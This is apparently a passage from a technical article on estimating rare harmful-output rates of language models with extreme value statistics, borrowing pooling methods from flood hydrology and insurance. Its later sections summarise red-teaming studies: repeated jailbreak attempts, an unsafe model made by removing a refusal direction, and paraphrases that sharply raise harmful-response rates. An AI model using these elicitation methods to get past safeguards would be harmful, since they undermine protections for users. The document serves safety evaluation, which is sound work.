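For a GPD shape ξ, v is about (1 + ξ)²/n, where n is the number of exceedances. If the shapes vary between categories with a standard deviation of 0.1 and ξ is near 0.1, then Z = n/(n + 121). The table compares the root-mean-square errors of three estimates.

| Exceedances in the category | Z | Own data only | Partial pooling | Collective shape only |
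|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.14 | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| 50 | 0.29 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| 121 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.10 |
| 500 | 0.81 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.10 |

With 50 exceedances per category, partial pooling halves the error of separate fits, but does only slightly better than giving every category the same shape. Using the same shape beats separate fits until each category has about 121 exceedances.

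These figures assume that the developer knows ω. The usual estimate of ω² is the variance of the categories' estimated shapes minus the part due to sampling noise. If the true ω is 0.1 and there are ten categories of 50 exceedances each, the estimated shapes have an expected variance of 0.034, of which 0.024 is noise. A variance computed from ten numbers is so imprecise that the estimate of ω² is negative in about 30% of tests.

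Bühlmann, Shevchenko and Wüthrich (2007), in *A "Toy" Model for Operational Risk Quantification using Credibility Theory*, set Z to zero when this happens, so every category gets the collective value. They apply the Bühlmann–Straub formula to a bank's losses above $1 million, divided into ten cells by type of business and risk. They estimate the exponent of a power-law tail, which equals 1/ξ. In their illustration, each cell's own estimate gets a weight of 0.45, which under their formula corresponds to ten losses per cell. The collective exponent is 3.16, so the shape ξ is about 0.32.

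They then repeat the calculation one level up, treating the bank as one of many. With an assumed industry exponent of 5.0 and a weight of 0.78 on the bank's own value, the bank's exponent rises to 3.56, and the estimates for all ten cells rise with it. A developer could use earlier language models in place of the other banks. Wang found almost no agreement between models on which subjects had the heaviest tails, so earlier models may be a better guide to the average tail shape than to how it differs between categories.

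### The index flood

Flood engineers face the same shortage of data. A dam may need to withstand a flood expected once in 1,000 years, on a river with 30 years of records. The index-flood method, which Dalrymple introduced in 1960, borrows records from similar rivers. As Requena, Chebana and Ouarda (2017), in *Heterogeneity measures in hydrological frequency analysis*, explain, it assumes that floods at all sites in a region have the same distribution apart from a scale factor:

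Q_k(F) = m_k · q(F)

Here Q_k(F) is the flood size that site k stays below in a fraction F of years, m_k is the site's index flood (usually its mean), and q is a growth curve shared by all sites in the region. The method estimates m_k from site k's data alone and q from the data of all the sites.

Hydrologists usually fit the growth curve with L-moments, which summarize a distribution through the expected gaps between ordered observations. The first L-moment is the mean, and the second is half the expected difference between two random observations. Dividing the second by the first gives the L-CV, which measures relative spread. L-skewness measures asymmetry by comparing the gaps above and below the middle of three random observations. L-moments don't square or cube the data, so one very large flood distorts them less than it distorts the ordinary variance or skewness. The software that Hosking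 describes in *Regional Frequency Analysis using L-Moments* averages the sites' L-moments, weighted by length of record, and fits a growth curve with a mean of 1.

For GPD exceedances with ξ below 1, both ratios depend only on the shape:

L-CV = 1/(2 − ξ)  L-skewness = (1 + ξ)/(3 − ξ)

The index-flood assumption is that exceedances have the same distribution in every category once they are divided by their category's mean. They then have the same ξ, so for threshold data this is the same as the common-shape assumption in GPD regression.

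The assumption holds exactly in the earlier two-category example, where both tails are exponential and B's exceedances are on average twice as large as A's. A test of 200,000 prompts gave 100 exceedances from B. When B's shape was estimated from B's data alone, one standard error in B's failure rate was a factor of about nine. If the two categories share a shape ξ, A's 9,900 exceedances are enough to estimate it almost perfectly, and the factor falls to about 2.2. The remaining error is mostly in B's scale, which the index-flood method does not pool.

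When the shapes differ, weighting by sample size relies too heavily on A, which would get 99% of the weight in the common shape while B would get only 1%. The Bühlmann–Straub formula instead weights each category by its Z. With ω = 0.1 and ξ near 0.1, A would get 69% and B 31%. The weights are closer because, beyond a certain point, more data from A don't help estimate how other categories differ from it.

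### Testing whether categories belong together

Hosking and Wallis (1993), in *Some statistics useful in regional frequency analysis*, proposed checks on whether a group of sites is similar enough to pool. The discordancy measure D flags single sites that do not fit. For site k, let u_k hold the L-CV, L-skewness and L-kurtosis (a similar ratio for how peaked the distribution is), and let ū be the average over K sites. Then

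D_k = (K/3)(u_k − ū)′A⁻¹(u_k − ū), with A = Σ_j (u_j − ū)(u_j − ū)′

*HOMTESTS*, the documentation for a software package, gives a cut-off of 3 for regions with at least 15 sites and lower cut-offs for smaller regions. Smaller regions need lower cut-offs because D can never exceed (K − 1)/3 in a region with K sites, and this limit is 3 for ten sites.

The heterogeneity measure H tests the group as a whole. The analyst computes V, the standard deviation of the sites' L-CVs weighted by length of record. A computer then simulates many regions in which every site has the same distribution (a flexible four-parameter form called the kappa) and the same length of record as the real site. If V averages μ_V in the simulations with standard deviation σ_V, then

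H = (V − μ_V)/σ_V

Hosking and Wallis call a region acceptably homogeneous if H is below 1, possibly heterogeneous if H is between 1 and 2, and definitely heterogeneous if H is 2 or more. Requena and colleagues explain that these cut-offs balance the error from pooling unlike sites against the gain from more data. They also caution that H depends on the kappa assumption and tends to be small in regions with few sites, even heterogeneous ones.

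A developer with few exceedances will often get a low H even when the categories differ. Suppose ten categories have 50 exceedances each and their true shapes vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1. H then averages about 0.7 and falls below 1 roughly 60% of the time. With 500 exceedances per category, it averages about 5. A low H from a small test therefore suggests that pooling will do less harm than separate fits, which matches the table above, but it does not show that the shapes are equal.

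H may also be the wrong test for exceedances. *HOMTESTS* summarizes a 2007 comparison by Viglione and colleagues that favours H when the regional L-skewness is below 0.23 and a version of the Anderson–Darling test when it is higher. The L-skewness of GPD exceedances is above that threshold whenever ξ is above about −0.25, and is 0.33 for an exponential tail. The Anderson–Darling version compares each category's whole distribution with the pooled one. Dividing each category's values by their mean or median makes the categories look more alike than they are, so the test's critical values are calculated by resampling the pooled data and repeating the division.

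### How much pooling helps when regions differ

Britain's 1975 Flood Studies Report chose hydrologically coherent regions and gave all sites in a region the same GPD shape, as *Bayesian spatial clustering of extremal behaviour for hydrological variables* (2019) recounts. *Accounting for Climate Change in Extreme Sea Level Estimation* (2022) describes a later study of sea surges in which pooling made the shape estimates more alike across sites and much less uncertain. This narrowed the intervals for extreme levels, but assuming a common shape narrows the intervals even when the true shapes differ.

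*A Bayesian spatial hierarchical model for extreme precipitation in Great Britain* (2017) compares a model with fixed regions to one that assumes only that nearby places have similar tails. When each region has a single shape parameter, a few very extreme storms can determine the estimated tail for the whole region, and the estimated extremes can jump at the region's border. The second model avoided these jumps. It also reduced the uncertainty of the estimates in every case, sometimes substantially, compared with fitting each location separately.

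As another compromise, *A regional Bayesian POT model for flood frequency analysis* (2008) uses data from the other sites to form a prior for the site of interest, then updates that prior with the site's own record. The sites no longer have to be related by an exact rescaling, so a long enough local record can outweigh the regional data.

A developer can't tell from this how much sharing information between prompt categories would improve the estimates. Rain gauges in one region share a climate, so there is a physical reason to expect similar tails. Whether prompts in Thai and Korean have similar tails depends on how the model was trained, and nobody seems to have measured this with enough exceedances.

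### A hierarchical model for the whole tail

Credibility treats each parameter separately, but a category's scale and shape estimates are negatively correlated, so a change in one should move the other. A hierarchical Bayesian model handles both at once. For an exceedance yᵢ in category k, it assumes

yᵢ ~ GPD(σ_k, ξ_k)

log σ_k ~ Normal(m_σ, ω_σ²)

ξ_k ~ Normal(m_ξ, ω_ξ²)

with priors on the two means and the two standard deviations. The share of prompts that pass the threshold, p_k, gets a similar model. Bayes' rule then combines the likelihood of the exceedances with these priors to give a posterior distribution, which describes how plausible each set of parameter values is after the test. A computer draws thousands of parameter sets from it, and the developer computes the failure rate for each draw and averages the results.

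The model shrinks ξ toward the common mean more strongly than it shrinks σ, because scales usually differ more between categories than shapes do. With 50 exceedances and ξ near 0.1, the standard errors of log σ_k and ξ_k are similar, about 0.21 and 0.16. If log σ_k varies with a standard deviation of 0.4, so that a typical scale is about 50% above or below the average, then Z is about 0.78 for the log scale and 0.29 for the shape. According to the 2022 sea-level paper, hydrologists have found very similar shapes over large regions for rainfall, sea levels and air temperature, although plains and mountains can differ. *Tail persistence of extremes at finite and asymptotic levels* (2026) goes further and uses one shape for all observations, while other parameters vary with covariates and unmeasured group effects.

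Priors on ξ matter because small samples can produce impossible estimates. Martins and Stedinger showed in 2000 that maximum likelihood sometimes gives absurd shapes for short flood records, and they proposed a prior that keeps ξ between −0.5 and 0.5, with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12. For daily rainfall, *A hierarchical Bayesian non-asymptotic extreme value model for spatial data* (2022) uses a normal prior with mean 0.114 and standard deviation 0.125, based on rainfall records from around the world. A prior this narrow carries about as much information as 77 exceedances, and using it in a model of prompts would add that information without any evidence that it applies to prompts.

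Cooley, Nychka and Naveau built an early model of this kind for daily rainfall in Colorado. *Bayesian Spatial Modeling of Extreme Precipitation Return Levels* (2005) uses separate hierarchical models for how often rain exceeds a high threshold and by how much. *A max-stable model for extreme precipitation* (2013) describes the model for the amounts, in which rainfall at different stations is independent given the GPD parameters, and Gaussian process priors make those parameters similar at similar locations. (A Gaussian process is a random surface whose values are more strongly correlated at closer points.) The model can therefore estimate extremes at places with no rain gauge, and Cooley and colleagues used it to map them. Prompt categories have no natural measure of distance, so a developer would have to define one between, say, legal questions and coding tasks before using such a prior.

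The independence assumption fails if a developer translates the same 1,000 prompts into ten languages, because scores in different languages will be correlated. The British rainfall model corrects for this kind of dependence by adjusting the likelihood.

### Averaging over the uncertainty

Putting each category's pooled estimates straight into the GPD formula, without the simulation, can give badly wrong results for rare failures. Suppose a random test of 10,000 prompts yields only five exceedances from category B, and they happen to average exactly 2, the true mean. Suppose also that the developer knows that the tails are exponential, that the average log scale across categories is zero (as in A), and that log scales vary with a standard deviation of 0.4.

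The weight on B's own data is then 0.44, and the pooled estimate of its scale is 1.36. At the failure level of 15 above the threshold, this gives the following results:

| Method | Chance that an exceedance from B reaches 15 | Error |
|---|---|---|
| True value | 5.5 × 10⁻⁴ | |
| Pooled scale put into the formula | 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 34 times too low |
| Average over the posterior | 2.5 × 10⁻⁴ | 2.2 times too low |
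| Average over the posterior, standard deviation 0.2 instead of 0.4 | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 48 times too low |

The averages use a normal approximation to the posterior. Averaging helps because the chance of a failure rises steeply with the scale. B's scale has about a one-in-ten posterior chance of being 2 or more, and those scales contribute most of the average.

But the last row shows that halving the assumed variation between categories cuts the estimated failure rate by a factor of more than 20. Ten categories give only a rough estimate of that variation, so the developer should put a prior on it and report how the estimated failure rate changes with that prior.

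### Pooling failure rates of language models

The closest published application to language models pools success rates instead of tails. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, introduce a model called HIP-LLM. It divides tasks into domains, such as coding and reasoning, and each domain into subdomains. If a language model succeeds on C of N tasks in a subdomain, then

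C ~ Binomial(N, θ)

θ ~ Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν)

where θ is the success rate in the subdomain, μ is the average success rate in the domain, and ν sets how similar its subdomains are. For known μ and ν, the expected success rate after the test is

Z · (C/N) + (1 − Z) · μ, with Z = N/(N + ν)

This is Bühlmann's formula, with ν in place of k. Information is not shared between domains, on the reasoning that success at coding is weak evidence of success at law.

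The method is "imprecise" because an assessor gives a range of priors for each of μ and ν instead of a single one. Someone who expects a reliability between 0.8 and 0.9, with confidence equivalent to 30 to 100 observations, has to translate those beliefs into ranges for the parameters of the two priors. The method computes the posterior for many priors within those ranges and reports the lowest and highest results. HIP-LLM then weights the subdomains by expected use, and it can treat uncertain weights as random. It also estimates the probability that the next n tasks will all succeed.

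Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues applied this method to GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Haiku 3.5 on two coding and two reading benchmarks. Success rates ranged from 42% to 91%, so failures were common. There was also little pooling, because the priors put the average value of ν at 25 or less. With ν in that range, one of the smaller benchmarks, which had 257 tasks, has a weight of at least 0.91 on its own result. With only two subdomains per domain, the data could provide little evidence that more pooling was appropriate.

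A simulation with a known overall success rate of 0.586 compared HIP-LLM with separate estimates and with HiBayES, an earlier hierarchical model. The small test had 100 to 1,000 tasks in each of four subdomains, and the large test had ten times as many. The table gives the absolute errors when each method used the correct usage weights.

| Method | Small test | Large test |
|---|---|---|
| Separate estimates, flat priors | 0.0078 | 0.0068 |
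| Separate estimates, priors centred on the true rates | 0.0064 | 0.0066 |
| HiBayES | 0.0110 | 0.0069 |
| HIP-LLM (range over priors) | 0.0044–0.0122 | 0.0063–0.0076 |

In the small test, HiBayES did slightly worse than separate estimates with flat priors. This is weak evidence against pooling, because the 90% intervals were about 0.06 wide and the comparison seems to use one simulated data set per test size. At least one of the large-test results for HIP-LLM must be wrong, because its posterior medians (0.578 to 0.580) lie below its 90% interval (0.583 to 0.602), and a 90% interval must contain the median.

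For failures too rare to appear in a test, HIP-LLM's estimate depends almost entirely on its priors. Suppose a subdomain has no failures in 1,000 tasks and the average failure rate in its domain is one in 1,000. The estimated failure rate is then 29 per million with ν = 30, 91 per million with ν = 100, and 500 per million with ν = 1,000. A pass/fail record doesn't include near misses that could help to choose ν. The model also assumes that tasks are independent, as when each starts in a new chat. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues warn against applying it to long agent sessions.

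Two parts of the method would still be useful in a tail model. The share of prompts that pass a threshold, p_k, is an ordinary success rate, so the same beta-binomial model can pool it across categories. A range of priors would also suit the standard deviation between categories. In the category B example, a range of 0.2 to 0.4 for that standard deviation gives a chance of failure between 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ and 2.5 × 10⁻⁴. That range misses the true value, but it is wide enough to show that the developer should not rely on either end.

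### When one category is dangerous

Partial pooling minimizes the average squared error over all categories. A developer may care much more about a single category whose tail is far heavier than the others, since that category can produce most of the failures. Pooling pulls that category's estimate toward the estimates for the harmless categories.

Suppose most categories have shapes near 0.1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and one has a shape of 0.4. In that category, an exceedance has a 1.8% chance of reaching a failure level that is ten times the category's scale above the threshold. If the category has 50 exceedances and its own data give a shape estimate of exactly 0.4, pooling reduces the estimate to 0.19. The estimated chance of failure is then 0.36%, a fifth of the true value. Averaging over the posterior raises it only to 0.45%. With 500 exceedances, the pooled shape is 0.34,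 and the true chance of failure is 1.4 times the estimate.

Statisticians have several ways to protect an unusual category. A heavy-tailed prior, such as a Student's t distribution, allows for occasional shapes far from the average. A mixture prior has a separate component for dangerous categories. A covariate in the prior mean lets the expected shape differ between, for example, categories with and without tools:

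ξ_k ~ Normal(γ₀ + γ₁T_k, ω_ξ²)

where T_k is 1 for categories with tools and 0 for the rest. Bühlmann and colleagues do something similar for banks by letting experts set the relative differences between cells in advance. The table shows the pooled shape under each prior when the category's own estimate is 0.40. (For simplicity, all rows use the sampling error for shapes near 0.1.)

| Prior | 50 exceedances | 500 exceedances |
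|---|---|---|
| Normal, mean 0.1, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Student's t with three degrees of freedom, same mean and standard deviation | 0.17 | 0.37 |
| Mixture: 95% of categories centred on 0.1, 5% on 0.4 | 0.22 | 0.38 |
| Normal, with a covariate that raises the mean to 0.3 | 0.33 | 0.38 |

Compared with a normal prior, the heavy-tailed t prior shrinks the unusual category's estimate less when the category has 500 exceedances, but slightly more when it has 50. For the same standard deviation, the t distribution is more concentrated around its centre than the normal. With 50 exceedances, the estimate of 0.40 has a standard error of 0.16 and could easily come from an ordinary category, so the t prior removes most of its difference from the other categories.

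The mixture prior does better, and it also gives the probability that the category belongs to the dangerous group. That probability rises from 5% before the test to 16% with 50 exceedances and 66% with 500. These figures depend on the developer's assumption that 5% of categories are dangerous, and ten categories are too few to tell whether 5% or 1% is right. Assuming 1% would lower the figures after the test to 4% and 27%.

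The covariate helps most when a category has a small sample, because it uses data from other categories that share the feature. But the developer has to know which feature matters, and the test must include enough tool-using categories to estimate γ₁. If only Thai sessions with tools are dangerous, the covariate would pull their estimated failure rate toward that of the harmless sessions with tools in other languages.

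Separate fits would not reliably find the dangerous category either. With a true shape of 0.4 and 50 exceedances, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.2. An estimate one standard error too low gives a failure chance of 0.41%, about the same as the pooled result. Separate fits would also produce false alarms. Among ten ordinary categories with 50 exceedances each, there is about a 40% chance that at least one has an estimated shape of 0.4 or more.

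The objection holds for small samples, whichever prior is used. A developer should report each category's own estimate beside the pooled one. If the two imply very different failure rates and the higher one would change a decision, the developer should test more prompts from that category. At a 95th-percentile threshold, going from 50 exceedances to 500 takes another 9,000 prompts.

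## When the categories are wrong

Testing more prompts from a category helps only if the category is sound, and it can be unsound in three ways. It can mix prompts with different tails, as "legal questions" would if it covered both parking fines and tax evasion. Prompts can be mislabelled, for instance when a language detector confuses Malay with Indonesian. Or the data may lack the feature that matters. Each fault leaves residual heterogeneity, meaning differences in tail behaviour among prompts in the same category. Splitting can fix a mixed category and relabelling can fix wrong labels, but neither can supply a missing feature.

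### How mixing produces a heavy tail

Suppose every exceedance Y in a category is exponential, but each prompt has its own rate Λ (one divided by its mean exceedance). Let the rates follow a gamma distribution with shape α and rate parameter r. Averaging over the prompts gives

P(Y > y) = E[e^(−Λy)] = ∫₀^∞ e^(−λy) · r^α λ^(α−1) e^(−rλ)/Γ(α) dλ = (1 + y/r)^(−α)

This is the survival function of a GPD with ξ = 1/α and σ = r/α. *Spatial hierarchical modeling of threshold exceedances using rate mixtures* (Yadav, Huser and Opitz, 2019) builds on this standard result to model extreme rainfall at 150 sites in Germany.

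The standard deviation of the rates divided by their mean is 1/√α, so ξ is the square of this ratio, and a ratio of about 32% gives ξ = 0.1. With that ξ, if the failure level is above the threshold by ten times the scale, each exceedance has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a failure. That is 22 times the chance under an exponential tail with the same scale, although no single prompt has a heavy tail. The exceedances that reach the failure level come from prompts whose rates average half the usual rate.

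A fitted ξ of 0.1 could therefore mean either that each prompt has a heavy tail or that the category mixes prompts with exponential tails. If deployment has the same mix of prompts as the test, the failure rate is the same either way. The difference matters if the mix changes or if the failure level is very far out in the tail.

The tail is an exact power law only if some prompts have rates arbitrarily close to zero. If no prompt's mean exceedance is above 4, for example, the category's tail eventually falls as fast as an exponential with mean 4. Yadav and colleagues cite a result for an intermediate case. If the prompts' means have an exponential tail, the mixture decays roughly like exp(−2√y) in suitable units, which is slower than any exponential but faster than any power law. A GPD has a single shape parameter, so it cannot fit a tail that looks heavy at first and light further out. *Modeling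 Falling Backgrounds with Exponential Mixtures* (2026) makes this point about tails that look heavy at moderate levels but stop at a maximum.

The two-category example shows how much this can matter. Category B's exceedances had mean 2, and the failure level was 15 above the threshold. Now let a tenth of B's exceedances have mean 4 and the rest mean 1.78, so that B's overall mean is still 2. The chance that an exceedance reaches the failure level is

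0.1 · e^(−15/4) + 0.9 · e^(−15/1.78) ≈ 2.5 × 10⁻³

An exponential fit with mean 2 gives 5.5 × 10⁻⁴, which is too low by a factor of 4.6. The dangerous tenth accounts for 92% of B's failures.

Letting the shape vary removes most of this error. A GPD with the same mean and variance as the mixture has ξ ≈ 0.09, and its estimate is too low by a factor of only 1.2. But at 60 above the threshold, its estimate is about eight times too high, because the real tail has become exponential again.

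### Mixing in language-model data

The clearest evidence of this effect in language models comes from repeated attempts at the same task. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied attacks on Claude, GPT-4, Gemini and Llama 3 8B using 159 harmful prompts, and attempts by the Pythia models at 128 mathematics problems. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, then k attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, or about e^(−pk). Here p acts as the rate and k as the severity.

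For each prompt, the chance that all k attempts fail fell exponentially with k, but the average over prompts usually fell as a power law, k^(−b). Schaeffer and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, this happens exactly when the density of p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, behaves like p^(b−1) near zero, as a gamma density with shape b does. Llama 3 8B was the exception. The attacks broke it on every prompt within the sampling budget, so it had no group of very resistant prompts, and its average fell faster than any power law.

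The result shows that prompts within one benchmark can differ enough to change the form of the tail. This tail counts attempts, so the result does not show that severity scores have heavy tails for the same reason. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri make a similar point about the pooled forecast, suggesting that the straight line Jones and colleagues found may reflect how harmfulness varies between the prompts in a dataset more than how a model's outputs vary in a given situation. If so, a new set of prompts could produce a different line even with the same model.

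### Wrong labels

In the original example, A's exceedances have mean 1 and all of B's have mean 2. If 1% of the prompts labelled A really belong to B, the exceedances labelled A are 99% from A and 1% from B, the same mix as the pooled sample in that example. An exponential fitted to them therefore makes the same error as the pooled fit, and the estimated failure rate for category A is 16 times too low. The overall estimate is only 1.9 times too low, because the prompts correctly labelled B still produce about half of all failures.

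Errors in the other direction are easier to make because A is so much larger. If B is 1% of use and a classifier labels 99% of the prompts in each category correctly, half of the prompts it labels B are from A, because 1% of A is as many prompts as 99% of B. The exceedances among prompts labelled B then have mean 1.5 instead of 2, and the overall estimate from separate exponential fits is about five times too low.

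Checking labels by hand can find such errors, but a random check has to be large. If a developer checks 300 prompts labelled A and finds no mistakes, the error rate could still be 1%. Checking the highest scores first is more efficient. In a test of 200,000 prompts with 1% of the A labels wrong, two or three of the ten highest exceedances labelled A would really come from B.

### Wording as an unrecorded feature

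Angell and colleagues, whose work appeared at the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, provide the best evidence that categories can miss something important. They first needed a cheap way to measure small elicitation probabilities. They used importance sampling, drawing responses from a less safe version of the model. For a query c and k sampled responses xᵢ, the estimate is

(1/k) · Σᵢ h(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ | c)/q(xᵢ | c)

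where h is 1 if the judge finds the response harmful and 0 otherwise, p is the probability under the original model, and q is the probability under the unsafe one. A harmful response that is 10,000 times as likely under the unsafe model counts as 1/10,000 of a failure.

They build the unsafe model by partly removing a direction associated with refusal while the original model writes. This direction is the difference between the original model's average internal activations on harmful and harmless requests. If the two models differ too much, a few responses with huge weights dominate the estimate, so they blend the two models' next-token probabilities and can switch back to the original model after a certain number of tokens. They choose these settings on 10% of the queries and use them for all queries.

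The method matched the estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples while using 10 to 20 times fewer. It could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples, whereas 500 ordinary samples would have a 5% chance of including at least one failure at that rate. The method also worked for flattery and made-up facts, on 20 leading questions each, and the gain was larger where the behaviour was rarer.

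But 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to reliably measure probabilities much below one in 10,000, and the comparison excluded queries whose samples contained no harmful response. The accuracy of the smallest estimates is therefore unproven. The method also requires access to the model's weights, and the experiments covered only single-turn queries to models that do not reason before answering.

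Pernice and Aranguri report a further gain on Qwen 3 4B. They blend the model with an unsafe version in varying proportions, measure how often each blend complies, and extrapolate the trend to the original model. Among prompts where the model never complied in 100 responses, they tested whether this method could pick out those where it complied at least once in 100,000 responses. The method matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer responses, and it beat importance sampling. However, this test measures how well a method ranks prompts, not whether its probabilities are right. Their importance sampling also drew only from the fully unsafe model, without the blending and switching that Angell and colleagues use to reduce its error.

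After making their estimates, Angell and colleagues asked Grok-3 to rewrite each query in 25 ways without trying to make it more effective. Grok-3 refused four of the 313 queries, which left 309. The paraphrases often changed the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million for a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes to 19% for its worst paraphrase.

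The most extreme starting values, such as 5 × 10⁻¹², are too small to take literally. The worst of 25 paraphrases will also usually look worse than a single original. But ordinary sampling confirmed that the differences are large. The table shows how many queries in a subset of 100 produced at least one harmful response when each version was sampled 100 times.

| Model | Original wording | Worst paraphrase |
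|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11% | 61% |
| Phi-4 | 5% | 31% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 64% |

A query and its paraphrase would normally fall in the same category because they share a topic and language and have similar lengths. If wording varies in the same way in test and deployment prompts, it only adds to the mixing within the category, but if it varies differently, reweighting the categories cannot correct the estimate. Suppose the dangerous tenth of B consists of prompts with a certain wording, and that wording is twice as common in deployment as in testing. B's failure rate is then 1.9 times as high in deployment, even though B's share of use is the same.

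### What "unseen" queries can test

Angell and colleagues also forecast the worst prompt in a larger set. If F(τ) is the share of test prompts whose elicitation probability is at most τ, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds τ is

1 − F(τ)^n

They pooled the 7,725 paraphrases, used a random 30% to estimate F, and compared the forecast with the other 70%. The forecast was reliable, and they describe it as a prediction for unseen queries.

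The paper doesn't describe grouping paraphrases by source query before splitting the data, and without that grouping the test and deployment sets almost certainly share source queries. Each source query has 25 paraphrases, so the chance that none of them lands in the test set is 0.7^25, or about 1 in 7,400. There is a 96% chance that all 309 source queries appear in both sets. The forecast is therefore tested on new wordings of queries already in the test set, and the result is little evidence of how well it would work on new queries.

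The extrapolation is also short, since the deployment set is only 2.3 times as large as the test set. The forecast uses the observed shares directly instead of fitting a tail, so it can't assign any chance to a probability above the highest one in the test set.

A stricter test would put all 25 paraphrases of a query in the same set, with about 93 queries in the test set and 216 in the deployment set. The test set would still contain about 2,325 prompts, but they would provide much less independent information. If half of the variance in log-probability came from differences between queries, those prompts would estimate the average log-probability only as precisely as about 180 independent prompts.

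### Detecting leftover mixing

A simple check is the coefficient of variation of the exceedances, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. It is 1 for an exponential tail and 1/√(1 − 2ξ) for a GPD with ξ below one half. Any mixture of exponentials with different means gives a value above 1. Del Castillo, Daoudi and Lockhart (2011) plot the coefficient against the threshold in *Methods to distinguish between polynomial and exponential tails*. A GPD gives a flat line, so a slope suggests that a single GPD does not fit.

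In the mixed version of B the coefficient is 1.11. With 100 exceedances from an exponential tail, its standard error is about 0.1, so the developer would see nothing unusual. The table combines the detection rates that del Castillo and colleagues found in simulations at the 5% significance level with the error from ignoring the mixing. It assumes gamma-distributed rates and, as in B, a failure level 7.5 times the mean exceedance above the threshold.

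| ξ from mixing | Relative spread of rates | Exponential fit too low by | Detected with 50 exceedances | With 100 | With 500 | With 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 32% | 4 times | 14% | 19% | 58% | 85% |
| 0.2 | 45% | 9 times | 30% | 48% | 98% | 100% |
| 0.3 | 55% | 15 times | 49% | 74% | 100% | 100% |

A test with 100 exceedances would thus usually miss mixing that makes the estimate four times too low. Del Castillo and colleagues note that a small enough sample always passes. They rejected an exponential tail for the dollar's daily falls against the yen, where the fitted ξ was only 0.07, but they used the 2,000 largest falls.

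They also propose a test that combines several thresholds, each leaving half as many exceedances as the one before. It is slightly less powerful than the plain coefficient against a GPD, but much more powerful when a tail is heavy and its coefficient is 1 at the lowest threshold. For one such distribution with 2,000 observations, the plain test detected the difference 38% of the time and the combined test up to 98%. Prompts could produce such a tail if light tails within each prompt offset the effect of mixing.

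General goodness-of-fit tests are a poor substitute for tests designed for mixtures. *Testing for Homogeneity in Mixture Models* (2013) compared several tests on simulated normal data with 200 observations, and the mixture tests did far better than the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which is a general test. One of the mixture tests, the C(α) test, checks whether the data are more spread out than a single parameter value allows. For exponential exceedances, it reduces to a test of the coefficient of variation.

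No test of the pooled exceedances can distinguish mixed exponential tails from heavy tails within each prompt, because a gamma mixture of exponential tails is exactly a GPD. If the score applies to each response, the developer can distinguish them by sampling the same prompts many times and comparing exceedances from the same prompt. Two such exceedances have a correlation of exactly ξ when gamma mixing alone causes the heavy tail and all prompts pass the threshold equally often, and a correlation of zero when every prompt has the same heavy tail. Fifty prompts with ten exceedances each, or about 10,000 responses, should usually be enough to detect a correlation of 0.1.

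This would show that prompts differ but not why. To see whether wording matters, a developer can paraphrase a few dozen prompts from each category and measure how much the scores vary between versions of the same prompt.

### When imperfect categories still help

Wrong categories can still improve on a pooled fit. The table shows how each fault affects the two-category example, assuming enough data to estimate every mean exactly. The numbers are failures per 100 million uses.

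| Fault | True number | Separate exponential fits | Pooled exponential fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 29 | 29 | 1.8 |
| A tenth of B has mean 4 | 129 | 29 | 1.8 |
| 1% of prompts labelled A belong to B | 57 | 29 | 2.0 |
| Classifier mislabels 1% of each category | 29 | 6 | 1.8 |
| Dangerous wording rises from 10% to 20% of B after the test | 245 | 29 | 1.8 |

The separate fits are closer to the truth in every row with a fault, though some are still badly wrong. They help because even poor labels separate some of the dangerous prompts from the rest.

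With less data, random error can outweigh this advantage. Suppose ten equally common categories all have exponential tails with mean 1, so there is no benefit to splitting them, and the failure level is 10 above the threshold. With 20 exceedances per category, separate fits overestimate the failure rate by a factor of 3.8 on average, compared with 1.2 for the pooled fit, again because overestimating a mean raises the estimated rate more than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. With 100 exceedances per category, the factors fall to 1.4 for separate fits and 1.04 for the pooled fit.

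As a rough rule, separate fits are better than a pooled exponential when each category has more than 1/s² exceedances, where s is the relative standard deviation of the categories' mean exceedances. The pooled fit estimates a typical category's mean with a relative error of about s, while a separate fit to n exceedances has a relative error of about 1/√n. For s = 0.2, the threshold is 25 exceedances per category.

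Label errors raise this number. If a share ε of prompts get a label at random, the differences between the labelled categories shrink to (1 − ε)s, and the minimum becomes

n > 1/((1 − ε)s)²

With half of the labels random, each category needs 100 exceedances instead of 25. Partial pooling softens the choice between the two fits.

Leftover mixing also affects whether to estimate the shape. When B is truly exponential, estimating the shape only adds noise. When a tenth of B has mean 4, by the large-sample formulas, estimating it gives a smaller error above about 50 exceedances. At 100, the typical error in B's failure rate is a factor of about four with an estimated shape and nearly six with an exponential. A developer with 100 exceedances usually can't tell which case applies, so it is worth computing both estimates and testing more prompts from B if they differ widely.

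## Finding categories from the data

More prompts from category B would show that its tail is mixed, but not what distinguishes the dangerous tenth from the rest. A developer with no candidate feature in mind has to search the test data for one.

Most existing tools for finding categories look for groups with poor average results. *Domino* (2022), for example, counts a group as a weak spot if a classifier's expected performance on it is lower than elsewhere by more than a set margin. But Chen and Zhou (2026) point out in *Generalized Linear Models for Extremes* that the covariates that shift the centre of a distribution may not be the ones that shift its extremes. Adverse economic conditions can make an extreme financial loss more likely while barely changing the median return.

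In the two-category example, suppose A's scores are exponential with mean 1. B's scores follow the same distribution up to the 95th percentile, but its exceedances average 2 instead of 1, which raises B's average score to 1.05. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between A and B, comparing averages takes about 3,600 prompts from B, while comparing tails takes about 320 (16 exceedances).

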